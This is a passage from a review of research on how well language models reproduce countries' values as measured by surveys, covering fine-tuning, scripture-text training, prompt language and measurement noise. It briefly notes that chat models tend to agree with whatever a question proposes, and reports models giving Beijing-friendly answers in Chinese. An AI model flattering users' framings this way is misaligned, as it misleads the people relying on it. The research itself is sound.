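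The result for new countries is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-2 had been trained on every topic in 44 other countries and could do well by repeating each topic's average rating. The training also lowered GPT-2's correlation with the English speakers' ratings collected by Schramowski and colleagues from 0.80 to about 0.71, and to between 0.61 and 0.67 when it was trained on the Pew data.

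Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, examined another drawback, the loss of differences between the answers. They gave six open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) descriptions of WVS respondents from 14 countries. Each description included the person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. They then trained the models on the answers of 20 respondents per country and tested the models on other people.

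Their two measures use the same similarity score. For a question with n ordered options, the similarity of answers a and b is

1 − |a − b| / (n − 1)

so answers 1 and 3 on a four-point scale have a similarity of 1/3. For unordered options, it is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between a model's answer and that of the person it is imitating. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both are then multiplied by 100.

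Training raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points but reduced diversity. Diversity was 37.9 among the real respondents. In the models, it was between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 in every model afterwards. In one version of Gemma-2, it fell to 0.5, which means the model gave almost everyone the same answer.

The diversity score combines differences between countries with disagreement within them. If half the people in each of two countries say yes and half say no, the score is 50, even though the countries are identical. The human score of 37.9 therefore includes ordinary disagreement among individuals, and part of the drop from humans to models reflects the loss of that disagreement. But a model that scores 0.5 can't be distinguishing countries either.

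Training made the models more likely to choose popular answers. They gave the most common human answer 39 to 42 percent of the time before training and 46 to 58 percent afterwards. The trained models also used fewer options than people did, averaging between one and two per question compared with 3.6. When the question was how much they trust people of another nationality, 54 percent of the real respondents chose "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a cautious answer that lies near most of the others. "Somewhat" would have been safer, because an answer that more than half of people give always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers.

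They also warn that training harms minorities, based on the Nigerian group that each model had matched worst, but the evidence is mixed. With the full training data, the match improved for three of the six models and worsened for the other three. When the researchers left the United States and Australia out of training, the match worsened for all six.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found that much of the variety in simulated answers disappears before anyone trains a model on surveys. Ziaei measured this by dividing the spread of simulated answers within a country by the real spread. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this ratio fell from 1.22 before any instruction training to 0.59 after the first stage, while the share of correctly predicted answers rose by less than one percentage point.

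Training a later version of this model on WVS answers raised its accuracy from 49.7 to 57.9 percent but reduced the spread from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria, the spread fell to 0.11. Sampling the model's answers more randomly did not restore the spread. Always choosing the most common answer to each question across all countries would have been right 52.6 percent of the time, and choosing the most common answer in each country would have been right 63.2 percent of the time. Even the most accurate of the 16 models tested scored below 63.2 percent, although that baseline has the advantage of being calculated from the test answers themselves.

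Some of this loss follows from the training target. A model rewarded for guessing one person's answer should choose the most likely answer, even if it can predict exactly how opinion divides. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) instead trains the probabilities of the answer's first word to match the survey percentages. But rewarding the right distribution doesn't always work. When Ziaei tried a reward of this kind on a smaller model, the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

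Training a model on one group's answers can also shift its largest errors to another group. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked the Polish model Bielik to answer as 63 types of respondent from China, Slovakia and the United States, rating how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. They then trained it on the five types it had matched worst, all American, using only their answers to non-religious questions. The average error for these five fell by 16.8 percent, but the five types it matched worst after training were all elderly Chinese.

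### Knowing a country's values and answering by them

A model might have information about what people in a country think and still not answer as they would. Wedgwood and colleagues' prompts come close to testing this directly, because playing a Jordanian and predicting a Jordanian's answer require the same information. Prediction worked better than role-play in all 13 pairs of language and country for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen, so these three models evidently had some information that they didn't use in the role. Claude did better at prediction in only seven of the 13 pairs, so it shows no such gap.

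Two older findings are consistent with this. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found that models can describe how a group's opinions are distributed but often fail to reproduce that distribution when they answer as its members. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites work by Kharchenko and colleagues in which models recognised that countries differ on Hofstede's dimensions but often did not adjust their advice to users accordingly.

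Failing to adjust to a user's country isn't always a mistake. A person who says "I am from Jordan" before asking whether divorce is justifiable may not want the average Jordanian's opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues deliberately leave open what a model should do in this case.

The gap between the information models hold and the answers they give is also too small to explain the weak match with surveys. The study of 90 societies asked for predictions without any role-play, and the correlations were still only 0.23 to 0.33. GPT-5.4 was tested in both studies. Asking it to predict more than doubled its gain on the WVS, but on everyday norms it was hardly better than a constant guess. For most everyday behaviour, either the models lack information about how societies differ or nobody has found a prompt that elicits it.

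The models' answers may reflect a country's reputation more than its values. Ramezani and Xu point out that English text about a country can come from its own people or from outsiders. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* makes the same distinction, and cites research in which people agreed about national characters, but their shared views did not match the measured personalities. The models did well on religion and public kissing, subjects on which many countries have a reputation that is often accurate. By contrast, few outsiders know much about how far Chinese people trust their institutions.

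A model's answers alone can't show how much it has learned about a country. *The Culture Within* (2026) gives models a statement about a country that contradicts what they may have learned about it. If a model then answers wrongly, it may never have learned the country's norm, or it may have learned the norm but based its answer on the statement.

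## How further training on Bible, Quran and news text shifts the values

Researchers can investigate where a language's apparent values come from by training a model on more text and repeating the questions. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) did this in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, using the WVS probes from the 2022 study. They tested whether training on Persian text, for example, would change the model's answers in German, and whether the new answers would be closer to those of real populations.

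### The same verses in four languages

Choenni and colleagues used Google's multilingual model mT5 in three sizes, with 0.3, 0.58 and 1.2 billion parameters. Like the masked models tested in 2022, mT5 learned by filling gaps in text, but its gaps can be several words long. They reused 237 of the WVS probes in the same 13 languages, so any awkward wording in the 2022 sentences affects this experiment too. They call the translations professional, whereas Arora and colleagues describe machine translation.

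For each probe, the researchers divided the probability of the first answer word by the sum of the two answer words' probabilities. If "important" has a probability of 0.02 and "unimportant" has 0.001, the result is 0.02/0.021 = 0.95. The 237 results form the model's cultural profile in that language. A country's profile is the shares of respondents who chose each side, with the middle options counted toward the nearer end of the scale.

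The texts for the additional training had different leanings:

- sentences from Wikipedia, as a neutral source
- the Bible
- the Quran
- English news articles from the New Yorker (left), Reuters (centre) and Fox News (right)

The first three exist in human translations into Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian, so the researchers could change the language of the training text while keeping its content the same. They trained mT5 on 2,000 or 10,000 sentences, repeated five times, using the same gap-filling task as in its original training. The training text included no survey questions.

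Before this training, the profiles of all three model sizes correlated poorly with the surveys. Yet any two sizes gave the same answer to at least 80 percent of the questions on average, with agreement ranging from about 95 percent in Romanian to between 63 and 72 percent in Serbian. Because each question had only two possible answers, a shared preference for common answer words could explain much of this agreement. For example, two models that each pick the positive word for a random 90 percent of the questions would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent. Security was among the subjects with the highest agreement, as it was for the three models of 2022.

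### Which answers changed

Further training on 2,000 sentences of news or Wikipedia text changed between 7 and 35 percent of the smallest mT5 model's answers, depending on the training text and the test language. Training on scripture changed slightly more, between 9 and 43 percent. The political slant of the news articles doesn't seem to have mattered much. Reuters, the centrist source, caused more changes than the New Yorker or Fox News, and neutral Wikipedia sentences changed about as many answers as the news did.

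After further training on 10,000 Bible sentences, the range was 10 to 60 percent. Romanian answers were the most stable and Vietnamese the least in the paper's charts, although Persian is the least stable in its text.

Training in a language had no consistent effect on the answers in that language. Persian Bible text changed 14 to 18 percent of the Persian answers in the three sizes of mT5, about half as many as text in the other languages changed. In the smallest model, Korean text changed 42 percent of the Korean answers, while text in the other three languages changed 19 to 29 percent.

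Chance explains some of these differences. Choenni and colleagues repeated the Bible training with other random seeds, which vary details such as the order of the sentences, and published the results for two of them. For Persian, Hindi and Korean text, the two sets of results are identical to the percentage point in all 13 test languages. Separate runs are unlikely to match this closely, so the chart probably contains a mistake. Only the results for Russian text differ between the two seeds, by 5.5 points on average and by 15 points for Vietnamese answers. Switching from Hindi to Korean text changes the figures by only 3.9 points on average. The results for Persian text are more distinct, differing from those for each of the other three languages by about 8 to 9 points.

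The four training languages mostly changed the same answers. Only 14 percent of the shifts occurred with just one of them. If each language had flipped a random quarter of the answers, about 42 percent of the shifts would have been unique to one language, because the chance that the other three all left a given answer unchanged would be 0.75³. The questions prone to shift varied with the test language.

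### Closer to other countries, not always their own

Choenni and colleagues then checked whether the changes brought the profiles closer to those of four countries with differing survey results. Each country has its own language among the 13. The table shows the change in correlation between each language's profile and its country's profile, averaged over the four training languages.

| Language and country | After Bible text | After Quran text |
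|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Serbian, Serbia | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Urdu, Pakistan | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | −0.14 | −0.15 |

Only the German answers moved closer to their own country's profile, but Bible text raised their correlation with Serbia's profile by 0.26, more than twice the gain for Germany's. The Vietnamese answers' correlation with Germany's profile rose by 0.15, while their correlation with Vietnam's fell.

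According to the paper, the training mostly improved the match with human data. Across all 13 languages, four countries and two scriptures, 55 of the 104 profile correlations rose, 43 fell and six stayed the same, so "mostly" is a little strong. Some of the rises may not be specific to any country, since the Tagalog profile moved closer to all four at once. The correlations remained low.

### Similarities between countries as a test

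A second comparison gave a more encouraging result. If a model has learned cultural values, its profiles should be alike for languages whose countries are alike, even if each profile is some way off. For each of the 78 pairs of languages, Choenni and colleagues calculated the similarity of the model's two profiles, did the same for the countries' survey profiles, and measured the Spearman correlation between the two lists. For the smallest mT5, it was 0.12 before the additional training. Afterwards it was:

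| Text | Persian | Hindi | Korean | Russian | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Quran | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Training on all four languages together restored the most similarity between countries. The researchers suspect that text in one language pushes all the profiles in the same direction, making them more alike, while a mixture preserves the differences. But the mixture also differed in content, because it contained only 2,500 verses, each in four translations, to keep the total at 10,000 sentences. Each single-language set contained 10,000 sentences of one translation. A fairer comparison would also have included a model trained four times over on the 2,500 verses in one language.

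It is also unclear whether the similarities are cultural. Indonesian and Malay are closely related, and Indonesia and Malaysia have similar survey profiles, so a model that simply gives similar answers to similar sentences would reproduce part of the survey pattern. Comparing the model's similarities with a measure of how closely the languages are related would show how large that part is. The 78 pairs also come from only 13 languages, so a bad translation into one language affects 12 pairs.

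In a similar test, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 chat models to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, the models argued for each side and also wrote neutrally, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages lay between the two sides. The models shared much of the resulting pattern, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. But the pattern didn't match WVS values or a grouping of countries into civilisations better than chance. All 11 models received the same translated prompts, so the researchers can't tell whether the shared pattern comes from the languages or from the wording of the prompts.

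### Tracing a shift to its training sentences

Training data attribution methods find the training examples behind a particular prediction. The direct way is to leave out one sentence, retrain the model and measure how much the prediction changes, but doing this for thousands of sentences would take thousands of training runs. Choenni and colleagues used TRAK, an estimate that takes less computation. Training on a sentence shifts the model's parameters in some direction. Roughly, TRAK compares this shift with the one that would make the answer in question more probable, and scores the sentence highly if the two point the same way.

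For every shifted answer, the researchers examined the 100 most influential sentences. If Persian and Korean Bible text both flip the German answer about interesting work from "unimportant" to "important" because of what certain verses mean, the Persian and Korean versions of those verses should both be among the top 100. But fewer than 5 percent of the most influential sentences for the same shift were translations of each other. Two random lists of 100, drawn from the 8,000 sentences left after the researchers set aside a fifth for checking, would share about 1 percent.

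The overlap was often larger when the training language stayed the same and the test language varied. It was up to 20 percent for Persian and Hindi text, 49 percent for Korean and 62 percent for Russian. Choenni and colleagues infer that the meaning of the training text may not be the main reason for the shifts.

The low overlap between translations is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The Bible repeats many of its points, so the Persian training could rely on some verses that praise work and the Korean training on others. The influence scores are also only estimates. A stronger check would be to remove the top 100 sentences, retrain and see whether the answer still flips, but the paper doesn't report doing this. A few long or unusual sentences may also change the parameters so much that they score highly for almost any question, which would explain the large overlap for Russian.

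One other hint that content matters is that the texts' effects differed most on religious questions, where one would expect the Bible, the Quran and Wikipedia to differ. However, this comparison counts only how many answers changed in each language, not in which direction.

### Answers near the tipping point

A simpler possible explanation for many of the shifts is that the two answer words were almost equally probable before the further training. The study counts a shift whenever the other answer word becomes the more probable one. If mT5 gives "important" a probability of 0.0101 and "unimportant" 0.0100, almost any further training could reverse the order, regardless of the text's content. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001, the odds would have to change by a factor of 20, so the answer would stay the same.

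This would explain why neutral Wikipedia text changed so many answers and why different training languages flipped the same ones. It would also explain why the affected questions differed between test languages, since word frequency and translation vary by language. Choenni and colleagues offer a similar explanation, speculating that the model's confidence in its values varies by language.

This could be tested with the existing data by checking how close each answer was to a tie before the training. If nearly all the flipped answers started with odds below two to one, the shifts would be little evidence of a change in values. But random flips would not be expected to raise the match with the similarities between countries from 0.12 to 0.55, so closeness to a tie probably isn't the whole explanation.

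### Training text that states opinions

The role of meaning is easier to test with text that openly takes sides. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained two chat models on statements from English-language party manifestos. Each statement was paired with a preferred and a rejected reaction, so that one version of each model learned left-wing positions and another learned right-wing ones. They then asked the models policy questions in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Training in English shifted the answers almost equally in all five languages.

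Here, the opinions in the text clearly did carry over. Weeber and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the mT5 experiments because a model's answers in Western languages shift together more readily, or because political opinions behave differently from cultural values. The training tasks may also matter, since filling gaps in a Bible verse doesn't require a model to agree or disagree with anything. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) also reports that training on English data brought models closer to WVS answers when the questions were in other languages. One version of Qwen2.5 improved in those languages but not in English.

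Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training text more precisely. They built 11 sets of English training examples, varying the share of answers that matched the majority view of one American group, such as Democrats, from 0 to 100 percent. The remaining answers matched the majority view of another group. On the questions covered by the training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the text. On other questions, their answers shifted in the same direction, but less.

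They also found that values can spread through text that contains no opinions. Models with a learned preference for one group answered 5,000 questions from ordinary tasks, including school mathematics problems. Smaller models trained only on these answers leaned towards the same group as the model that had written them. A text's visible content therefore does not always show how it will affect a model's values. This is only loosely comparable to training on scripture, because human translators, rather than a model, wrote the Bible text.

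The same study gives mixed evidence for the tipping-point explanation. Liu and colleagues tried to make models switch from one group's answers to the other's. The table compares models that had no preference after either of two training stages with models that favoured the same party throughout.

| Preference throughout | Switched after a prompt told them to | Switched after further training |
|---|---|---|
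| None | 58% | 27% |
| Republican | 2% | 20% |
| Democratic | 14% | 26% |

Neutral models were much easier to shift with a prompt but only slightly easier to shift with further training, the kind of change made in the mT5 experiments. After three training stages, the gap for further training was wider, at 50 percent compared with 25 and 28. A neutral model isn't necessarily undecided, however, because it could give firmly Republican answers to half the questions and firmly Democratic answers to the other half.

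### Adding a language from the start

Further training on a few thousand sentences can't show what a language contributes during a model's original training. *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* (Kim and Baek, 2024) studied this by comparing finished models on WVS questions that named a country. Yi, trained on large amounts of English and Chinese, matched non-Western countries better than the other models did. Llama 3, whose training text was over 5 percent non-English, matched Asian countries better than Llama 2. But Llama 3 was also trained on more than seven times as much text in total, so the languages may not be the reason.

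In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) removed such differences by training 40 small models themselves, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They measured where each model placed 1,000 English concepts between pairs of opposites, such as "wedding dress" between red and white. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language moved the English concepts more than changing the random seed did, although the margin was uncertain for some languages. The difference remained when both models were trained on the same amount of English.

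A second language therefore changes how a model represents English words. Some of the pairs of opposites, such as individual and collective, concern values, but Mukherjee and colleagues measured the positions of words, not survey answers. A concept could move towards "collective" without changing which answer the model prefers.

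## Chat models questioned in different languages and formats

The masked models of 2022 may have matched value surveys weakly because they handled languages such as Korean badly. Chat models handle languages such as Danish and Korean far better, so researchers can use them to test this explanation. If it is correct, models that are better at a language should match its speakers' values more closely.

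### Language skill and cultural match

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale prompted chat models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, but English and Portuguese are spoken in several, so answers in English and Portuguese also show which country's values a model defaults to. The researchers compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

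Because chat models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, the researchers told each model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and write down the answers, rather than asking for its opinion directly. The prompts didn't mention a country. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each answer as for, against or neither. Seven answers in favour and three against give a score of 0.7. The researchers compared these scores with the share of real respondents in favour, taken from the joint data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and measured the match as a profile correlation over all topics.

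A model may match a population better because it knows the language better, or because its answers are less erratic. To separate the two, the researchers fitted a regression of roughly this form:

match = a constant for the model + a × self-consistency + b × language skill

Self-consistency is the correlation between a model's scores across repeated answers on the same topics. Language skill is the model's average result on standard tests in that language. The researchers estimated a separate b for each model family in each language. A positive b means that greater language skill goes with a better match.

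| Prompt language | b for Gemma | b for OpenAI | Models closer to Americans than to the language's own countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | positive | 0.11 | 6 of 6 |
| Danish | positive | 0.009 (not significant) | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | positive | −0.19 | 5 of 6 |
| Portuguese | positive | 0.089 (not significant) | 0 of 6 |

Gemma improved with language skill in every language, whereas the OpenAI models improved significantly only in English and got worse in Dutch. Rystrøm and his co-authors suggest that language skill helps until a model understands the questions well, after which other things matter more. That is plausible, since the smallest Gemma model had a lot of room to improve. But each slope rests on only three models, so a single model can determine whether it is positive or negative. The Dutch slope is negative even though the researchers describe a notable improvement with GPT-4o,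 the newest of the OpenAI models. The results are good evidence that better Dutch doesn't guarantee a better match with the Dutch, but only weak evidence that it makes the match worse. Nobody appears to have repeated the regression with 2026 models.

### Real countries match one another better

The highest correlation any model reached with the survey results was about 0.4. Most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95, so the Dutch survey results would very probably match Denmark's better than any model's answers do.

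People in all these countries favour some things on the list much more than others. A model with a correlation of 0.4 therefore fails to reproduce a good part of what the countries have in common, as well as whatever is particular to Danes, so ignorance of Danish culture can't be the only cause. Erratic answers certainly contribute, and labelling errors may too, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, sorted the answers in all four languages.

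To measure how consistent people are, the researchers drew repeated samples from the survey data. The samples correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country, and every model was less consistent than people were, even in English. The human figures look low, probably because the samples were small. Suppose the share in favour averages 50 percent and varies between topics with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Two samples of ten people would then correlate at about 0.77, and two samples of a thousand at more than 0.99.

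### How noise lowers a correlation

Random noise in a model's answers makes its scores more spread out, but the extra spread has nothing to do with the survey. The correlation therefore falls. The standard attenuation formula gives the size of the fall:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model's scores × reliability of the survey's scores)

Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. If a model's noise-free scores would correlate with a survey at 0.8, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the model and 0.99 for the survey, the observed correlation is

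0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

Averaging repeated answers improves reliability with little effort. With ten answers per topic, a reliability of 0.4 rises to 0.87, and the same model would score 0.74.

Self-consistency had the largest effect in the regression, with a coefficient of 0.62. If the researchers left self-consistency in its original units, a model that is 0.1 more consistent has a match about 0.06 higher. Noise alone could produce an effect of this size. For a model with a true correlation of 0.7, the formula gives 0.38 at a reliability of 0.3 and 0.44 at 0.4, which is also a difference of 0.06. So the coefficient may only mean that researchers can measure steadier values better, without those values being any closer to people's.

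Correcting for noise raises the best match, but probably not to the level of a real country. With a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.4 would become 0.4/√0.5 = 0.57.

The formula also limits how far noise can explain the weak correlations in the 2022 study. Arora and colleagues used one wording per question, so the reliability of the scores across wordings is unknown. If it was 0.5, mBERT's average correlation of 0.15 with the WVS would rise to 0.21. XLM-R's average of −0.01 would barely change because it is already so close to zero.

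### Reversed options and missing midpoints

Averaging over many answers removes noise that varies from one answer to the next, but not a consistent preference for the first option on the list. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured how much such preferences affect the answers of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions from the WVS and Pew surveys, each with four ordered answers and results for 15 countries. In one test they reversed the order of the options, and in another they asked the models for the number of an option instead of its text.

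Both changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model exceeds this threshold if it moves one step in the same direction on about 35 percent of the questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a country's average can shift by a hundredth of a point while a model's answer can only change by whole steps. Even so, the distance between a model and a country may depend on the layout of the answer options.

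This problem affects comparisons between languages less. If a model favours the first option equally in Turkish and Korean, both sets of answers shift together and the order of the countries stays the same. A stronger preference in one language distorts the comparison, but Khan and colleagues could not test for this because they did not vary the language.

They also tested values indirectly, through hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated which applicant they preferred. Requiring the models to give reasons before rating changed the average preference by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, for letters that differed in long-term versus short-term outlook, but by only 0.015 for letters that differed in power distance. Changing the number of points on the rating scale changed the average by at most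 0.09. Requiring reasons is arguably more than a change of format, since a model that reasons about a letter first may have grounds for judging it differently.

Adding a neutral option removed GPT-4o's apparent preference for some nationalities. Earlier researchers had made the model choose between saving lives in one country and saving lives in another, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale.

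The 2022 probes had no midpoint either. A masked model that gives "important" a slightly higher probability than "unimportant" gets a positive score, even if a person with an equally slight preference would have ticked the middle box.

### Predicting the rest from a few dimensions

Studies often test a model on a few dimensions and then describe it as close to some culture in general. To test this practice, Khan and colleagues had the five models answer the VSM for 65 countries, 13 per model, and grouped countries with similar scores. They grouped them once using all six Hofstede dimensions and again using every smaller set of dimensions. Agreement between two groupings is about 0 if the groups are random and 1 if they are identical.

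Agreement with the full grouping was close to chance with one or two dimensions and exceeded 0.8 with nearly all of them. Some rise is inevitable, because a set of five dimensions includes five of the six in the full set. The published scores of real countries gave similar results, so the finding reflects Hofstede's dimensions more than it reflects language models. The dimensions measure fairly separate things, which is a good reason not to infer a model's views on authority from its views on thrift.

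### Steering by prompt

For the 15 countries with survey answers, Khan and colleagues also told the models which country's perspective to take. They measured the distance between a model's answers and people's, and divided it by the average distance between two countries. This ratio was 6.14 with an existing role-play prompt and 1.94 with a prompt that a program had optimised on half of the questions.

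Always answering with the average of all 15 countries would give a ratio of about 0.7, since the average is closer to each country than the countries are to one another. The optimised prompt was much worse than ignoring the country. Rounding doesn't explain this, because a model that knew every national average and picked the nearest option would have a ratio of about 0.6.

The figure of 6.14 is suspicious. If countries typically have a spread of 0.114 on a question, two countries differ by about 0.16, and 6.14 times that is 0.99. The models' answers would have had to differ from people's by almost the full length of the scale on every question. A scaling error or badly coded answers probably inflated the number.

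### Steady when repeated, unsteady when reworded

Chat models now give fairly stable answers when a question is repeated word for word. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) put 63 questions from the VSM and the WVS to ten chat models in 11 languages, asking each question 12 times and varying only technical settings. The 2025 preprint reports that 87 percent of the answers agreed with the most common one, ranging from 76 percent for Llama 3.1 to 94 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For JEV, which returns probabilities instead of text, Asseri and Asseri report a reliability of 0.997.

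The wording of a prompt can affect a model's output considerably. In Amayuelas and colleagues' study of political topics, 88 percent of the variation in the neutral passages was between prompts given to the same model in the same language on the same topic. Removing the randomness from text generation hardly changed this. The prompts differed in more than wording, since they asked for news articles, reports or editorials on various aspects of a topic, but these known differences explained only a small part of the variation.

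A vague question can leave it unclear whether the model should answer as a human or as an AI. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 how important leisure time was in its life, it sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", adding that an AI doesn't need leisure. They discarded all answers to prompts that didn't ask for a human perspective. Most earlier studies had used such prompts, so some of the differences they found between languages may reflect how often the model answered as an AI.

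The instability that Khan and colleagues found therefore persists, but it affects broad patterns less than single answers. JEV answered as 12 Saudi and 12 American characters, with the request formulated in eight ways, and the difference between the nationalities had the same direction in all eight. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* tested two other prompts, one with a different question and one with a scale from 0 to 100, and all four models still placed the societies too close together.

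### Prompt language against a named country

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté separated the effect of the language from that of the country. For example, they asked models in Turkish for either a human perspective or a Turkish person's perspective, and in English for a Turkish person's perspective. Naming the culture improved the match with survey answers more than using the local language did. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English, which the researchers had not expected.

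On the WVS questions, the models' answers varied between countries about as much as people's do, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the weak correlation. A good part of the variation must have been in the wrong direction.

Their models date from 2023 to early 2025, but newer ones behave much the same way. In the experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, switching from English to a local language moved the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only Gemini's answers moved closer to the survey results.

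*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used requests for advice instead of survey questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, and two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Mentioning the user's country in an English prompt made the advice 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations more collectivist than it was for English prompts that named no country. Using the local language without naming the country made it 0.3 to 0.75 standard deviations more collectivist than the same baseline.

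When the prompt already specified the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models use language in different ways, but chance is also a reasonable explanation. The usual correction for testing three models requires a p-value below 0.0167, and the values were 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini. The raters may also have judged the same advice differently in Hindi and in English.

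Everyday norms are a partial exception. The study of 90 societies repeated part of its test in local languages, covering 16 societies and 30 situations. The correlations with the survey rose by 0.04 to 0.12, a sizeable gain given that most started below 0.35. Some of the gain may come from the questionnaire, because the prompts used the survey's own translations and so gave the models the same wording respondents had read. Official translations can differ considerably. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out that "having casual sex" in the WVS became sex with frequently changing partners in the German version and sex outside a formal relationship in the Arabic one.

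Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner test, since respondents in both countries filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. Asseri and Asseri found that the gap between JEV's Saudi and American characters was smaller in Arabic, and that the language of the questions contributed more to this reduction than the language of the character descriptions.

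### Chinese and English

Several studies compare Chinese with English, a pair for which psychologists have clear expectations about the direction of the difference. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models' answers reflected fairly consistent values within one language but could reflect different ones in the other. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT's answers were more holistic and gave more weight to relationships in Chinese than in English, matching how East Asians respond in psychological experiments. The Chinese model ERNIE showed the same tendencies. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute that these tendencies are robust.

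Later results are mixed. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 explained behaviour in slightly more collective terms in Chinese, which fits the psychological research. But their descriptions contained more objects in English, although the same research predicts richer backgrounds in Chinese. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports significant differences between the two languages on only two of Hofstede's six dimensions each for GPT and DeepSeek, and on fewer for the other models.

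Chinese prompts can also change answers for reasons largely unrelated to the values of Chinese people. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in Nature found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence what models write about China.

### Sixteen prompt languages and the World Values Survey

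The study of political topics by Amayuelas and colleagues is the broadest recent test of whether language effects follow a value survey. In the neutral passages, the prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. Almost all of the language effect was specific to individual topics, so no language leaned consistently to one side.

Noise also lowers the correlation in their data between the average of ten models and the eleventh, which is 0.61. From the published variance figures, the reliability of one model's pattern is about 0.50 and that of the ten-model average about 0.90. By the attenuation formula, the correlation without noise must be about 0.91 (0.91 × √(0.50 × 0.90) = 0.61), so the models share nearly the whole pattern.

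To judge how much of the language effect could come from the translated prompts, the researchers compared interchangeable words within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". After correction for noise, swapping these words moved the neutral passages by 0.163 units, while changing the language moved them by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. This comparison is close to the control that the 2022 study lacked. Wording alone had more than half the effect of language, so there may still be a real language effect, but it would be a good deal smaller than the raw differences.

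To compare the results with the WVS, the researchers found matching questions for 11 topics and averaged the survey responses for each language, weighting countries by their number of native speakers. None of the 11 correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. The test was underpowered, as the researchers acknowledge. If only one topic followed the survey, its correlation across the 16 languages would have to reach about 0.66 to be significant. A topic with a true correlation of 0.5 would reach that threshold about one time in five.

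The measure may also hide value differences because it only shows where neutral passages fall between passages arguing for and against a position. If a model writes more warmly about religion in Arabic whether it is arguing for religion, against it or staying neutral, the neutral passages stay in the same place between the two sides. The lack of a match with the WVS is therefore weaker evidence against cultural values in the models than it would be if they had answered survey questions directly.

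### Whose values the default answers resemble

The models' lean towards rich Western countries is among the older findings that have held up best. Tao and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), gave five GPT models WVS questions in English, and the answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models from the United States, Europe and China all leaned towards the same four of the 11 countries studied: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. These models were fairly neutral on most subjects and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. When JEV was given no character to play, its answers were closer to those of its American characters than to those of its Saudi ones.

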